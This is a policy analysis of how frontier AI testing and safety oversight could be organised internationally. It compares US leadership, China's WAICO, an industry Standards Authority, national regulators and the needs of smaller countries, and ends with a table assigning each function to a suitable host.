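The United States could make a testing body effective faster than any other state. Most leading developers are American, so the US government can order them to cooperate, and a common standard with its support would quickly cover most of the market. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

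President Trump shows little interest in an international regulator. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI and again called the concerns a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). He has also described worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". But his administration still takes part in the Network, so it apparently objects less to common measurement than to common rules. OpenAI's proposal might therefore get further if it covered only how to test self-improving systems and let each country set its own limits.

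Other countries would have little protection under American leadership. The US government would fund and host the infrastructure, control access to the models and decide who sees the results. A British or Canadian tester could do nothing if that government changed its policy. Allies could reduce this risk by signing an agreement that gives each of them a permanent copy of the software and six months' notice before anyone withdraws access. The US could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

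China has gone further in legal terms. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state agency describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty. Governments normally have to ratify a treaty after signing it, so the signing does not prove that WAICO is operating.

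WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither Xinhua nor InfoCom's Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) mentions a budget, voting rules or any plan to test models, so most of the six questions have no answer yet. China argues that the organisation would give developing countries a part in AI governance. InfoCom reports that President Xi Jinping offered them 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars and objected to putting one country's security above that of others.

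Western governments will doubt the independence of a body that China proposed and hosts, just as Beijing would doubt one in Washington. But countries need not choose between the two camps. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai before he welcomed the call. States that belong to both groups could propose small joint projects, such as a common incident form, so that neither superpower would have to adopt the other's proposal.

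Britain hopes to act as an "honest broker". Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and would pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The G20 has an advantage over the Finnish-Norwegian group because the United States, China and the EU are all members. But it has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so it can endorse a testing method but not run a laboratory.

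Burnham also argued that Britain was well placed to broker an agreement because it is America's closest ally, but this is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Britain would also risk losing access to American models if it confronted the United States over the terms. Its best chance is to ask the G20 for something narrow, such as a standard report format and a common definition of an incident. These would be useful even if Trump refused to discuss any limits.

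### The companies' own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

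Officials should treat the authority as a plan, because OpenAI has confirmed the project but not a launch. OpenAI said on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, sources familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Anyone who reads that the authority is already operating can check for a published charter, a named chief executive and a list of members.

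The model for the companies' plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA works because the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, and gives a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the power to review its rules and overturn its penalties. The plan copies FINRA's private ownership but, so far, leaves out the public supervision. Its enforcement powers are also unsettled, and if membership is voluntary, a company that faces a penalty can leave.

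The plan still has advantages. The three companies know how frontier models fail in training, can pay for the work and could agree on a standard much faster than 31 governments. They already work together in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that identifies good practice, supports research and helps its members, which also include Microsoft, share information. A certificate would be especially useful for the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord, although the deadline for hiring them may pass before the authority can certify anyone.

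The most serious objection is that the companies would pay the organisation that judges them. If three companies each paid a third of the budget, the authority could lose a third of its income by criticising one of them. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

Competition is another concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned of "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He fears that the leading companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. If certification cost $5 million per model, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.025% of its revenue to certify one model,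 while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay 10%. The authority could base its fees on revenue, but the founders would have little commercial reason to propose this.

Governments can use the authority's technical work, such as a good standard for recording how a model behaves during training, as regulators already do with industry standards in other fields. But they should accept its certificates only if people from outside the industry hold most of the seats on its board, a public body approves its rules, and the director can publish a bad result without the companies' consent.

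### Regulators that own their tests

A regulator with its own tests can act on what it finds. It can design each test around a legal duty, demand access and defend the result in court. The EU has gone furthest in this direction. CNA reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yet Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. The two positions are compatible if the EU enforces the Act in its own market while an international institution deals with developers and test sites outside it.

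In a letter reported by caleaeuropeana.ro, Finland and Estonia also called for an independent European ability to evaluate the most advanced models. Finland was promoting a UN institution at the same time, so it evidently does not see the two as alternatives. The letter also calls for investment in European frontier models. If the EU makes that investment, it should keep its testers separate from the officials who manage it, since officials who back a developer have a reason to want its models to pass.

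Australia announced a similar plan on 10 November 2026. To operate there, frontier developers would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. This division is good because the scientists would not decide penalties and could challenge the regulator's reading of a test. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds for which companies the law would cover.

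Few countries can afford this arrangement or make it effective. A developer will accept many demands to stay in the EU market, but it may leave a small market rather than give a new regulator access to its most valuable model. Separate tests for 30 regulators would also duplicate work, which shared infrastructure is meant to avoid. A regulator that has based a fine on its own test has a reason to defend that test even if it is flawed, so an outside institute should review any test that could lead to a penalty.

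### What smaller countries need beyond a seat

Under any of these arrangements, a country without large developers could have a vote but no influence. Delegates who cannot read a test log must rely on those who can, and the countries that draft the technical papers will settle most questions before the meeting. Singapore, which has no developer comparable to the American ones, has gained influence through its institute's work on the Network's joint exercises.

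Staff are the greatest need. Short courses can help, and WAICO's founders may see Xi's 5,000 training places as an answer, but trainees need permanent jobs when they return, or companies will soon hire them. Trainees will also tend to use the tests they learned, so a government should send its staff to more than one country. Employing ten specialists at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year.

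Computing power can cost less than that. A hacking test that used a billion tokens would cost $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. An institute needs its own machines to examine an open model without relying on the developer's servers. Eight graphics chips, the number in Pour Demain's trial, would cost $240,000 at $30,000 each, and the institute would also have to pay for the server, electricity and staff. It will rarely get the weights of a closed model just by offering to pay for them.

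Tests in local languages also take little staff time, and nobody else is likely to make them. If a country put 600 questions to five models and two people each spent three minutes reviewing every answer, the review would take 300 hours in total, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Human review is worth doing because the Network's exercises showed that automatic graders are less reliable in some languages than in others. Neighbouring countries could share the work. Kenya, which already belongs to the Network, could develop Swahili tests with Tanzania and Uganda.

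These countries also need some written rights. A member should be able to propose a test, read the logs of any test that concerns it, and ask a second laboratory to repeat a result it doubts. It should receive warnings at the same time as the largest contributors do. Even Australia, which has its own institute and cybersecurity agency, learned of its Medicare breach only after 12 weeks. A warning will help a smaller country only if someone there is on duty to receive it and knows what to do.

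### Matching each task to a host

Governments can choose different arrangements from the five for different functions. If methods, secure testing and treaty inspection have different hosts, a dispute over inspections need not stop anyone from using the shared software. Separate hosts also prevent one government or company from controlling the whole system. However, they require more coordination, and a small country may struggle to send experts to several bodies. Common report formats and a single contact office in each country would reduce that burden.

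| Function | Suitable host | Reason | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, software and report formats | Network of national institutes | Members have the expertise, and anyone can keep a copy | Non-members can comment and use the results |
| Secure tests of unreleased models | National institutes, or a small group of allies | Developers will trust only a few sites with their secrets | Notice before anyone withdraws access |
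| Standards for developers' internal controls | Companies' authority | The companies know their own systems best | A public body approves the standards |
| Approval of laboratories and proficiency tests | An intergovernmental body | No laboratory should mark its own examination | A fixed pass mark and automatic suspension |
| Incident reports | A pilot among willing states, later a UN institution | The victim may be in any country | Urgent warnings go directly to cybersecurity agencies |
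| Treaty inspection | A new body under the treaty | Rivals will not accept each other's institutes as inspectors | Equal rights for both sides, and no veto over findings |
| Orders and fines | National regulators and the EU | They have legal powers and answer to courts | Outside review of their tests |
| Local-language tests and training | Regional centres | Neighbours can share languages and staff | Permanent posts, with money from several sources |
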